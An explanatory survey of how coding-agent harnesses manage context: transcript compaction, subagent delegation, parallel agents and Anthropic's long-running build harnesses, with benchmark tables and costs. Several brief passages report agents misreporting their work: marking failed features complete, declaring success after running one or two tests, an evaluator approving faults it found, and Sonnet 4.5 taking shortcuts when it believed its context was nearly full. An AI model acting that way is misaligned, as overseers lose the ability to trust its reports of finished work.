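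An ordinary transcript keeps a copy of a file for every time the agent read it, even after edits have made the copy outdated. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 3,207 file reads on one benchmark, 26% were repeats. In CORVUS, the model registers a file instead of reading it into the transcript, and before every call the harness puts the current text of all registered files at the end of the prompt. With CORVUS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 28 steps per task on that benchmark instead of 45. Success rates changed by less than 1.5 points for each of the four models Zheng and colleagues tested.

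The dollar savings are less certain because the published costs charge every input token at full price. The file block comes after a transcript that has grown, so the provider can't read it from the cache. If the block held 10,000 tokens, sending it 28 times at Sonnet's $3 per million would cost $0.84. Rereading all 1.67 million input tokens of an average ordinary run from a cache at a tenth of the price would cost about $0.50. New text adds to both bills, but with caching the 50% saving could shrink a lot or disappear.

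### Memory management as a joint skill

These systems make it harder to attribute the limit to either the model or the harness. The untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B had a success rate of 58.4% when GPT-5.1 managed its transcript. Training added only 1.8 points, so most of the gain was available without changing the model that wrote the code. But GPT-5.1 is the stronger model, and its summaries may have helped Qwen fix the bug as well as save space.

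The two contributions are easier to separate in Gao and colleagues' smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 7.0% of issues with a 128,000-token window. After training, it solved 43.4% with the compression tool and 32,000 tokens, and 37.6% in the standard harness with 256,000 tokens. Most of its improvement was therefore in fixing bugs. The remaining 6 points depended on both a model that had learned to use the tool and a harness that offered it, and a window eight times as large didn't make up for the tool's absence.

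Companies also train models with their own form of compaction. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor trains its Composer model to summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that when Codex CLI compacts in the middle of a turn, it puts the initial instructions in the position used to train OpenAI's models. Models trained this way may lose some of the benefit in another harness.

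A method that works with one model may also fail with another. When Salle and colleagues deleted old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't fall.

SWE-MeM's model did better on long tasks because it learned to keep its transcript under 32,000 tokens. This complicates the claim that training is removing the limit, because the result doesn't show how well the model would use a full window.

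## Delegating work to subagents

A subagent reads the text and returns only a short report, so most of the text never enters the main transcript, whereas elision and summaries shorten a transcript after the model has read the text.

### What delegation saves, costs and loses

Suppose an agent has to find out how ten parts of a codebase work, and each search takes 30,000 tokens of files and search results. If the agent does the searches itself, its transcript grows by 300,000 tokens, which would overflow a 200,000-token window during the seventh search. If a subagent does each search and returns a 1,500-token report, the main transcript grows by 15,000 tokens plus the ten short briefs assigning the searches.

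Delegation can also reduce the total amount of text that the models process. Suppose a task needs ten searches, each search takes ten model calls, and each call adds 3,000 tokens to the transcript. Every call resends the transcript, so one agent making all 100 calls would process 3,000 × (100 × 101 / 2), or about 15 million input tokens. If each search goes to its own subagent, each subagent processes 3,000 × (10 × 11 / 2) = 165,000 input tokens, and all ten process 1.65 million.

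Real systems seldom save that much, and many use more tokens than a single agent would. Subagents can't see each other's transcripts, so several may read the same file, and the main agent often has to reopen it before editing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) estimates that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. It attributes the increase to duplicated context, messages between agents, and the summaries agents write for one another.

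The main agent also loses information. A 1,500-token report is 5% of what the subagent read, and the subagent chooses that 5% based on a brief. Suppose the brief asks where login sessions expire. The subagent names the right function but doesn't mention that the billing service also calls it, with times in minutes instead of seconds. The main agent changes the function and breaks billing. Unlike elision, which leaves a stub, a report doesn't show that anything is missing. Delegation can also fail for simpler reasons, as in LOCA-bench, where Claude's subagents lacked the tools to reach the data.

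### A planner that writes no code

In *CodeDelegator*, Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tried to show that accumulated text harms agents, then built a system to avoid it. Their pilot used 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent to look up or change bookings. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 both in a plain loop that makes one tool call at a time and as a CodeAct agent, which acts by writing and running Python. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, they sorted the tasks by how often four other models had solved them.

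| Difficulty (tasks) | Plain loop: success rate, length | CodeAct: success rate, length |
|---|---|---|
| Low (17) | 88.2%, 7,800 tokens | 82.4%, 12,400 tokens |
| Medium (20) | 62.5%, 10,500 tokens | 60.0%, 16,300 tokens |
| High (13) | 19.2%, 10,700 tokens | 26.9%, 21,100 tokens |

In the CodeAct runs, longer transcripts went with lower success on the easy and hard tasks but not the medium ones. Fei and colleagues conclude that debugging output from one subtask distracts the model during the next, which they call context pollution. But a failing agent makes more attempts and gets more error messages, so failure could equally well have caused the longer transcripts. CodeAct's 7.7-point advantage on the hard tasks also amounts to only one task out of 13. All average transcript lengths were far below 100,000 tokens, and none of the tasks involved changing a codebase.

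One system divides the work between a Delegator, which plans but never writes or runs code, and a series of Coders, each of which gets one subtask and an empty transcript. Every brief from the Delegator states the goal and its constraints, the input data, and the names and types of the results to return. The Coder writes code, runs it and corrects it for up to 20 rounds, then returns a status, its results, a summary and, if it failed, a short diagnosis. The harness discards everything else, including failed attempts. The Delegator then accepts the result, starts a new Coder with a better brief, or changes the plan.

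Data passes between agents as Python objects, so no model has to read or retype it. In one example, a Coder receives a price table of 847 rows and 12 columns, removes duplicates, converts the prices to dollars, and returns a table of 821 rows. The Delegator sees the table's name, size and type but none of its roughly 10,000 cells.

| Test and model | Plain loop | CodeAct | CodeDelegator |
|---|---|---|---|
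| τ²-bench retail, DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.6 | 70.2 | 82.0 |
| τ²-bench airline, DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| τ²-bench retail, GPT-5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.9 |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| MCPMark, DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 38.4 |

The first four rows show gains of 2 to 5 points over the plain loop. Fei and colleagues also measured how often four attempts at the same task all succeed. On the airline tasks, DeepSeek's rate rose from 36% in the plain loop to 46% with CodeDelegator, but GPT-5's stayed at 42%. The gain was much larger on MCPMark, whose 127 tasks involve long series of operations on files, GitHub, Notion, web pages and databases. The plain loop scored higher only on the database tasks, with 52.4% against CodeDelegator's 41.7%. Fei and colleagues suggest this is because a loop of database commands can fail halfway and leave the data inconsistent.

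Two ablations on MCPMark suggest why CodeDelegator works. Replacing the typed briefs and results with ordinary messages lowered the score by 4.7 points. Also merging the two roles into one agent brought the total drop to 10.5 points, leaving a score of about 28%, close to CodeAct's. But CodeDelegator was also allowed more work, since it could start Coders up to 100 times with 20 rounds each, while the single agents had to stop after 200 steps. Fei and colleagues don't report costs, so we can't tell how much extra work the gain required.

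### Handing the legwork to a smaller model

Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested delegation on real software projects and measured its cost. Their harness runs Claude Code unchanged but intercepts its calls to the model. The harness sends the main session's calls to a leading model, in most tests GPT-6.1 Sol, with a window of up to a million tokens. It sends subagents' calls to a small model on a local GPU, either Qwen3.8-27B or the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-2B, with a window of 131,000 tokens.

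A short instruction tells the main model to have subagents find the relevant code, reproduce the bug and run the tests, and to make the changes itself. Each subagent's report should be at most 150 words and include file paths, line numbers and exact error messages. The instruction also tells the main model to check any fact that its fix depends on, because reports can be wrong.

The table gives the number of tasks solved and the main model's average cost per task on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer engineering jobs.

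| Tasks | Sol alone | Sol with Qwen3.8-27B | Sol with MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 ($0.24) | 46 ($0.11) | 47 ($0.13) |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 ($0.62) | 63 ($0.23) | 62 ($0.27) |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 ($2.11) | 29 ($0.70) | 30 ($0.71) |

The samples are too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but the savings are clear even after accounting for caching. Paying a provider to run Qwen would add about 10 cents to a DeepSWE task, for a total of $0.81. Delegation saved more on longer tasks. When Sol working alone had needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost to about a quarter of the original. When Sol had needed fewer than 25, delegation cut it to about 60%, and 11% of those tasks became more expensive. Delegation also raised the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

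Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved 5 and MiniCPM none. As subagents, they did nearly equally well because the main model gave them narrow jobs. For an average DeepSWE task, Qwen's subagents ran about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. When Gu and Lin removed the instruction, Sol with MiniCPM solved 22 of the 50 tasks instead of 30. Even without a small model, with Sol running its own subagents, the instruction cut the cost to 60% of the baseline. The number of tasks solved rose from 29 to 34, which may be chance.

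Delegent provides less evidence about context rot. The baseline was ordinary Claude Code, in which Sol already started subagents on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, so most of the legwork stayed out of the main transcript in both conditions. Delegent reduced the tool output that reached the main model by only 11 to 12% on DeepSWE. For every system, Gu and Lin also reran any attempt that failed after compacting its main transcript, with the full million-token window. Those reruns removed most of the cases in which a shorter main transcript could have made a difference.

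The savings also depend on how the main model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it edits and takes 18 turns per DeepSWE task, compared with 84 for Sol. Opus therefore had less work to delegate, and its cost fell only to 69%. Its briefs to subagents averaged 130 words, compared with 45 for Sol.

### Isolation with a single agent

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that can isolate a subtask without a second agent. The agent issues an "open" command when it starts a subtask and a "close" command with a short result when it finishes. On the next call, the harness replaces everything between the two commands with the result. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, and the agent can still hand independent jobs to other agents in parallel.

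In one example, an agent is moving Nushell, a command-line program, to a new version. While updating its parser, the agent opens a subtask to check that the code compiles, reads the errors and repairs them. It closes the subtask with a result such as "targeted crates compile" (crates are Rust's code packages) and returns to the parser. The compiler output disappears from the agent's input, but the unfinished parser work stays. Text before the "open" command doesn't change, so the provider can still read it from the cache.

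Xiang and colleagues compared five ways of managing context within Codex, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main benchmark, SWE-Milestone, has 98 dependent milestones across seven software projects.

| Method | Milestones resolved | Average input per call | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Codex | 14 | 131,200 | $681 |
| Trimming old text with a second model | 12 | 92,800 | $1,099 |
| Subtasks one level deep | 13 | 87,300 | $596 |
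| A subagent for every subtask | 17 | 65,300 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 19 | 72,300 | $461 |

Spine and the subagents both halved the average input and resolved more milestones than ordinary Codex. With one run per project, the difference between 19 and 17 milestones could easily be chance, and the difference between 19 and Codex's 14 is only moderately strong evidence of an improvement. The subagent version clearly cost more than Spine. It made 32,650 model calls to Spine's 8,792, and the average call cost about 5 cents in both, so the extra $1,289 came from the additional calls. On one Nushell milestone, the main agent made 12 calls to wait for its subagents and tried 14 times to start one, and a session limit blocked three of those attempts. Few developers would use a subagent for every subtask, so the comparison shows a worst case for the cost of delegation.

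Closing a subtask shortened the next input by a median of 23,045 tokens, close to the saving from one search in the example above. An agent working on a Spine subtask also sees everything its parent task has seen, so it needs no brief. But the subtask starts with a long transcript, whereas a subagent starts with a nearly empty one. If the subtask is delicate and the parent's transcript is already long, a subagent may do better.

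The method depends on the agent closing the subtasks it opens. On three of the projects, Xiang and colleagues removed the markers that show the agent which subtasks are open. The average input rose from 60,000–78,000 tokens to 118,000–129,000, and the agent resolved fewer milestones on each project. Limiting subtasks to one level, with no nesting, also raised the average input, to 83,000–100,000 tokens.

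Spine also worked in the Pi harness, though it didn't always save tokens. With Qwen3.8-27B, it raised resolved milestones from 8 to 14 but used 13% more tokens because the agent kept working where it had previously stalled.

### A model that calls itself on parts of its input

An ordinary subagent helps with text that the agent would otherwise search for itself. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) extends delegation to the prompt itself. Its harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only the prompt's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. The model writes code that searches or splits the text, and the code can call a language model on any piece. The harness cuts off long printed output so that the model can't fill its transcript by printing everything.

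A program makes the calls, so the model doesn't have to write each request. To count the security problems among 5,000 bug reports, it could write a loop that sends 50 reports at a time to a second model and adds up the answers. A main agent that starts subagents one at a time would have to write a hundred requests. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a system as a stack of frames, with only the top frame in the running model's context. A Spine subtask, by contrast, still has its parent's text in context.

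Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on inputs of very different lengths, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. The table gives scores in percent. The code questions are multiple-choice questions about repositories. In the other two tests, the model classifies the entries in a long list and combines the results, singly or in pairs.

| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Single entries (131,000 tokens) | Pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
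|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no model calls | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in a variable, one level of calls | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Text in a variable, up to three levels | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the code questions, nearly all of the gain came from moving the text out of the prompt, in part because the text no longer overflowed the context window. One level of model calls added 4 points, and three levels added nothing. Coding agents gained as much from moving the text. Claude Code with Opus 4.1 scored 12% with the text in its prompt and 62% with the text in a file. Qwen3-Coder 480B did best with no model calls, scoring 66%, and fell to 44% with three levels. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and each added level gave it more chances to do so.

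The calls to subagents mattered when the answer depended on nearly every line. A keyword search can't classify thousands of entries by meaning, so the model has to read them all in pieces. Most coding work is more like the code questions, where a good search finds the few relevant files.

Costs were usually modest. A code question cost $0.11 with one level of calls and $0.13 with the whole text in the prompt. But costs varied a lot because a model can start any number of calls. Without a warning in its instructions, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

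### Anthropic and Cognition on parallel agents

In all of these systems, one agent decides what happens next. Companies have argued more about whether several agents should work at the same time. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against it in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (12 June 2025). In Yan's example, one subagent builds the background for a clone of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands its brief and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the main agent has to combine them.

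Yan argues that copying the original request to both subagents would not be enough, because each still makes choices about style that the other can't see, and the results clash. Yan concludes that agents should share their full transcripts, and that every action contains decisions that may conflict with another agent's. The safest design is therefore one agent working in sequence, with a summariser for very long jobs.

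A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a success with parallel agents. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents that search the web at the same time, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 leading Sonnet 4 subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split the task among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

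That gain came with much higher token use. Anthropic's agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On another web-search test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens, and Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a single agent on the same token budget.

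The two companies disagreed less about programming than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other. Yan approved of Claude Code's subagents, which at the time mostly answered questions and wrote no code. Anthropic had also had trouble with vague briefs. When its subagents were asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

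Both have since changed their positions, in different directions. Anthropic's January 2026 article, which gave the estimate of 3 to 10 times as many tokens, is more cautious than its first article. It describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

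Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses several agents in its products but lets only one of them write code. The clearest success is a reviewer that sees the finished change but none of the conversation that led to it. It finds an average of two bugs per change that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan says the reviewer works best with no shared context, which is an exception to the 2025 rule about sharing everything. Yan offers context rot as one explanation, since the reviewer starts with a short transcript after the coder has worked for hours. A fresh reader also questions assumptions that the coder has stopped noticing. Yan gives no figures to separate the two causes.

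Cognition also lets a manager agent split a large job among other Devins, but this took more work than the company expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote them as if their subagents had the same context they did. Yan still calls free-form networks of negotiating agents mostly a distraction. Well-known demonstrations, such as teams of agents building a compiler, had a simple test of success that most software projects lack.

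Both companies sell agents, and neither has published its tests. But they had reputations for opposite views on this question and arrived at similar advice for code, which makes the advice more credible.

### Which coding subtasks divide well

A subtask suits a subagent when the main agent can describe it fully in a short brief and use the answer without knowing how the subagent reached it. Finding where a program handles payments, for example, may require reading dozens of files to produce a few paths and line numbers. Reproducing a bug and running a test suite are similar. In Delegent, a 2-billion-parameter model did these jobs well enough. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests delegating when a task means exploring ten or more files, and keeping quick fixes in the main session because starting a subagent adds more work than it saves.

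Another reason to delegate testing and review is that the checker doesn't need to know why the code was written as it was. But Anthropic's January article warns that such subagents often run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, so their instructions should require running the full test suite.

Some edits can also run in parallel if the decisions they depend on have already been made. Anthropic gives the example of updating the error handling in three files to match a fourth. Separate subagents can also build a website's front end and back end once the format of the messages between them is fixed. Two subagents shouldn't edit the same file, and one agent should handle parts that need constant adjustment to each other.

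Anthropic's guidance is mixed on whether to split the planning, writing and testing of a single feature among subagents. Its January article advises against it because each handoff loses the reasons behind earlier choices. Its April guide recommends a chain of subagents for these stages, with a written specification passed from one to the next, but also advises keeping dependent steps in one session. CodeDelegator's gains seem to favour the chain, but its subtasks produced results that a program could check, such as a table with no missing prices. Code for a feature can be harder to check, because a function can have the right name and types and still rest on an assumption that another part of the program contradicts.

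Debugging also depends on shared knowledge, since each failed attempt narrows down what to try next. CodeDelegator passes on a short diagnosis and discards the attempts, so a new Coder may repeat an experiment that the diagnosis left out.

A related problem, which Yan lists as unsolved, is how a subagent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing. If one of three subagents learns that the project is about to replace its date library, the other two keep writing code for the old library until the first finishes and the main agent reads its report.

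## Anthropic's harnesses for long-running coding

When a coding job is too long for one context window, a harness can split it across sessions and use written notes to pass the work from one to the next. Anthropic has described several such harnesses, built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all since replaced by newer models. Its engineers changed the harnesses as the models changed, so their accounts show which parts they thought were making up for a weakness in the model. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and most of the reports rest on single runs.

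### Files that connect the sessions

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that compaction alone was not enough to keep Claude working productively for days. Even Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many context windows, fell short of a production-quality web application when told only something like "build a clone of claude.ai". Sometimes the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the application to run again. Other times, late in a project, a new session saw how much already worked and wrongly declared the job done.

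Both failures can be explained without context rot. In the first, the model plans poorly and ends up filling its context window, and in the second, it makes a misjudgement while its transcript is nearly empty.

Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different job from all the others. This session, the initializer, sets up the project and leaves four things behind:

- a script, init.sh, that starts the application;
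- a log called claude-progress.txt, where each session records what it did;
- a first commit in Git, so that later sessions can see the history of the code;
- a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a mark that says it does not work yet.

In one entry, the steps are to click the button that opens a new chat and check that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it than plain text, according to Anthropic staff members Prabaker and Wilson (2026) in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*.

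The agent begins every later session by checking which directory it is in, reading the log, the Git history and the feature list, starting the application with the script, and running a basic test to make sure nothing is already broken. It then picks one feature that doesn't work yet, builds it, and tests it in a real browser. If the feature works, the agent commits the code, updates the list and the log, and ends the session.

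This is slow. A demonstration package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, uses the same two kinds of session with a list of 200 features. According to its instructions, a coding session can take 5 to 15 minutes, so completing the list at one feature per session would take about 17 to 50 hours.

The log is most useful for recording what the code can't show, such as failed approaches. In its advice on long scientific computing jobs, Anthropic calls these the most important thing to write down, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. Its sample entry records that one equation solver could not handle a particular system, and names the solver that replaced it.

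The feature list guards against stopping early only if its marks are accurate, and the agent that builds a feature also marks it as working. In *MULTI-STEP SWE*, agents often reported failed work as complete. Testing in a browser should catch some of these errors, but Anthropic doesn't report how many marks were wrong.

### Context anxiety and the end of resets

Ending a session after each feature also dealt with a problem specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, the model began to wrap up its work too early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety".

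In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 still rushed after compaction summarized its context. Resetting the context and giving the model a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps stopped the rushing, but made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and lengthened runs.

Cognition met the same behaviour when it rebuilt Devin for Sonnet 4.5, a model that broke the company's assumptions about how to design an agent (*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2025). According to fischerafael's retelling in *The model that learned to worry*, Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it estimated that it was near the end of the window, and its estimates of the space left were precise but too low. The model's estimate, rather than the actual space left, therefore triggered the shortcuts, so context anxiety is a different limit from overflow and context rot.

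Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that the early wrapping-up disappeared when the same harness ran with Opus 4.5, and describes the resets as "dead weight" from then on. Rajasekaran dropped them and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. In their talk, however, Prabaker and Wilson say that Opus 4.5 still showed context anxiety and Opus 4.6 did not. Both accounts describe the same work at Anthropic, so at least one is wrong about which model made the difference. Neither gives a success rate with and without resets.

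The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Anthropic's test of three models with the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding hard-to-locate facts online. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its token budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to newer models being better at choosing what to keep in a summary. Part of the gain must come from the newer models being better at research, but that alone would not explain why a larger budget didn't raise Sonnet's score.

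Models' note-taking has also improved. Anthropic had its models play Pokémon with a folder for saving notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had 10 files organized into folders, including lessons from its own defeats, and had won three gym badges. Harnesses that rely on written handoffs or summaries therefore depend on how well the model writes them.

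Some outside developers still prefer resets. In July 2026, slhck.info (2026), a programmer's blog, described a routine of written handoffs and fresh sessions, which its author uses because he or she finds compaction too opaque. A reset leaves a file that a person can read and correct before the next session starts, and this remains an advantage even with a better model.

### A planner, a builder and a tester

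Rajasekaran's harness for building whole applications used three agents. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because a wrong detail in the plan would spread into everything built on it. The generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser as a user would and graded each sprint against fixed thresholds. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator got a list of faults.

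Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished. One sprint, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

The harness used a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. A separate agent is still inclined to be generous, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, decided that they didn't matter, and approved the work. Correcting this took several rounds of changes to its instructions.

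Rajasekaran compared the three agents with a single agent on the same one-sentence request to build a program for making retro video games. Both setups used Opus 4.5.

| Set-up | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors opened, but the game ignored all input |
| Three agents | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with rough physics and one impassable wall |

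The single agent's output looked right on screen, but the link between the characters and the game engine was broken. The evaluator caught faults of this kind. In one case, the web server treated the word "reorder" in the address for reordering animation frames as a frame number and returned an error.

The full harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent and took 18 times as long, so the comparison doesn't show that three agents are better than one at the same cost. The harness's planner had also specified 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted. For $200, the single agent could have had 22 attempts, or one long session with an instruction to play the game and fix whatever failed. Rajasekaran tried neither, and was also the only judge of the two results. In this run, the model working alone from a short request stopped after 20 minutes with a program that didn't work,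 though its context window probably had plenty of room left.

### What Opus 4.6 no longer needed

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt cut many parts at once, and the results got worse, but it was hard to tell which of those parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and checked the results. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the sprints turned out to be unnecessary with the new model. The table shows how the harness changed.

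| Part | Earlier harness, Sonnet 4.5 | Three agents, Opus 4.5 | Three agents, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the transcript grows | Reset between sessions | Automatic compaction | Automatic compaction |
| Division of the work | One feature per session | Sprints | One continuous build |
| Plan | Feature list from the initializer | Specification from the planner | Specification from the planner |
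| Testing | The coding agent tests its own work | Evaluator after every sprint | Evaluator after the whole build |
| Shared memory | Files and Git | Files and Git | Files and Git |

Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started coding at once and built a smaller program. The evaluator stayed too, but Rajasekaran found it useful only for work at the edge of what the model could do alone. For easier parts it had become unnecessary overhead.

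Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness by asking it for a music production program that runs in a browser. The planner took 4.7 minutes and cost $0.46. The rest of the work took three rounds.

| Round | Building | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 7 min, $71.08 | 8.8 min, $3.24 |
| 2 | 1 h 2 min, $36.89 | 6.8 min, $3.09 |
| 3 | 10.9 min, $5.88 | 9.6 min, $4.06 |

The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. In the first round, the generator worked for over two hours without sprints and stayed coherent. But the evaluator then found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, both of which the specification required. After the second round, the record button still captured no sound. The three tests cost $10.39 in total, and the repairs they led to cost $42.77, about a third of the run's cost. The finished program worked, but the evaluator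 could not judge the music because Claude can't hear.

This run cost less than the game maker, but it built a different application, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler harness saved money. Rajasekaran also published no scores for the runs with a single part removed. The evidence that Opus 4.6 could do without sprints is one large program it built without them, in a harness that still had a planner and an evaluator.

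Anthropic concluded from these changes that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service designed around that problem. The service stores a complete log of every session outside the model's context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it. If a future model needs a different compaction method, developers can switch to it and still have the text the old method discarded.

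The lesson also applies to fixed rules about length. At Prabaker and Wilson's talk, an audience member proposed set thresholds for a "smart zone" and a "dumb zone". Neither speaker endorsed them, and Wilson said the choice between fresh sessions and one long session should depend on tests of the particular job.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

The largest of these projects went back to fresh sessions, although its model, Opus 4.6, supposedly no longer needed them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described an experiment in which 16 copies of the model wrote a compiler from scratch in Rust, without internet access. Over two weeks, the agents used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. That is about a million input tokens, 70,000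 output tokens and $10 per session.

The resulting source code has 100,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens per line, it alone would fill a million-token window, so no session could have read all of it and still had room to work.

The harness was a loop that started a new session in a fresh container whenever the last one ended. No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message each other. An agent claimed a job by writing a text file, named after the job, into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, Git rejected the second claim and that agent chose something else. Each session read the project's notes, usually took the next obvious problem, merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and deleted its claim.

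Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, since nobody was watching the agents. The test program printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to a file, to keep useless output out of the transcript. It put ERROR and the reason on one line so that a text search would find both. Because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests, a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them, with the sample fixed for each agent.

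Parallel work went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, a single huge program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard open-source compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and compiling some of those with GCC instead narrowed it down. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different set of files.

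The finished compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as SQLite, Redis and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has clear gaps:

- It borrows GCC for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the output into a runnable program, were still unreliable, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
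- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisation switched off.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is an outside review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language. According to Willison, Lattner was generally impressed.

Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking functions that had worked. Carlini added an automatic check that blocked such changes, but still couldn't remove several of the gaps. Every session began with an empty transcript, so a transcript carried over from earlier work can't be the cause. The pattern resembles the results of *CHAINSWE* and *SlopCodeBench*.

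Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. Opus 4.6 was the first whose compiler could. This is good evidence that the model mattered, although Carlini doesn't say whether the harness stayed the same. The project was also unusually suited to agents, because C compilers have thorough tests and a trusted reference to compare against.

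### A harness fault that looked like a weaker model

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude had got worse. An AI executive at the chip company AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Cowork. The models had not changed, and developers who called them directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

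| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to keep replies very short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

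The second change is the easiest to mistake for context rot. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the transcript, so on later turns the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because by then the cached copy had expired and the provider would have to process the whole text again. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. The model could still see what it had done but not why, so it forgot decisions, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also changed the start of each request, so requests missed the cache, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits so fast.

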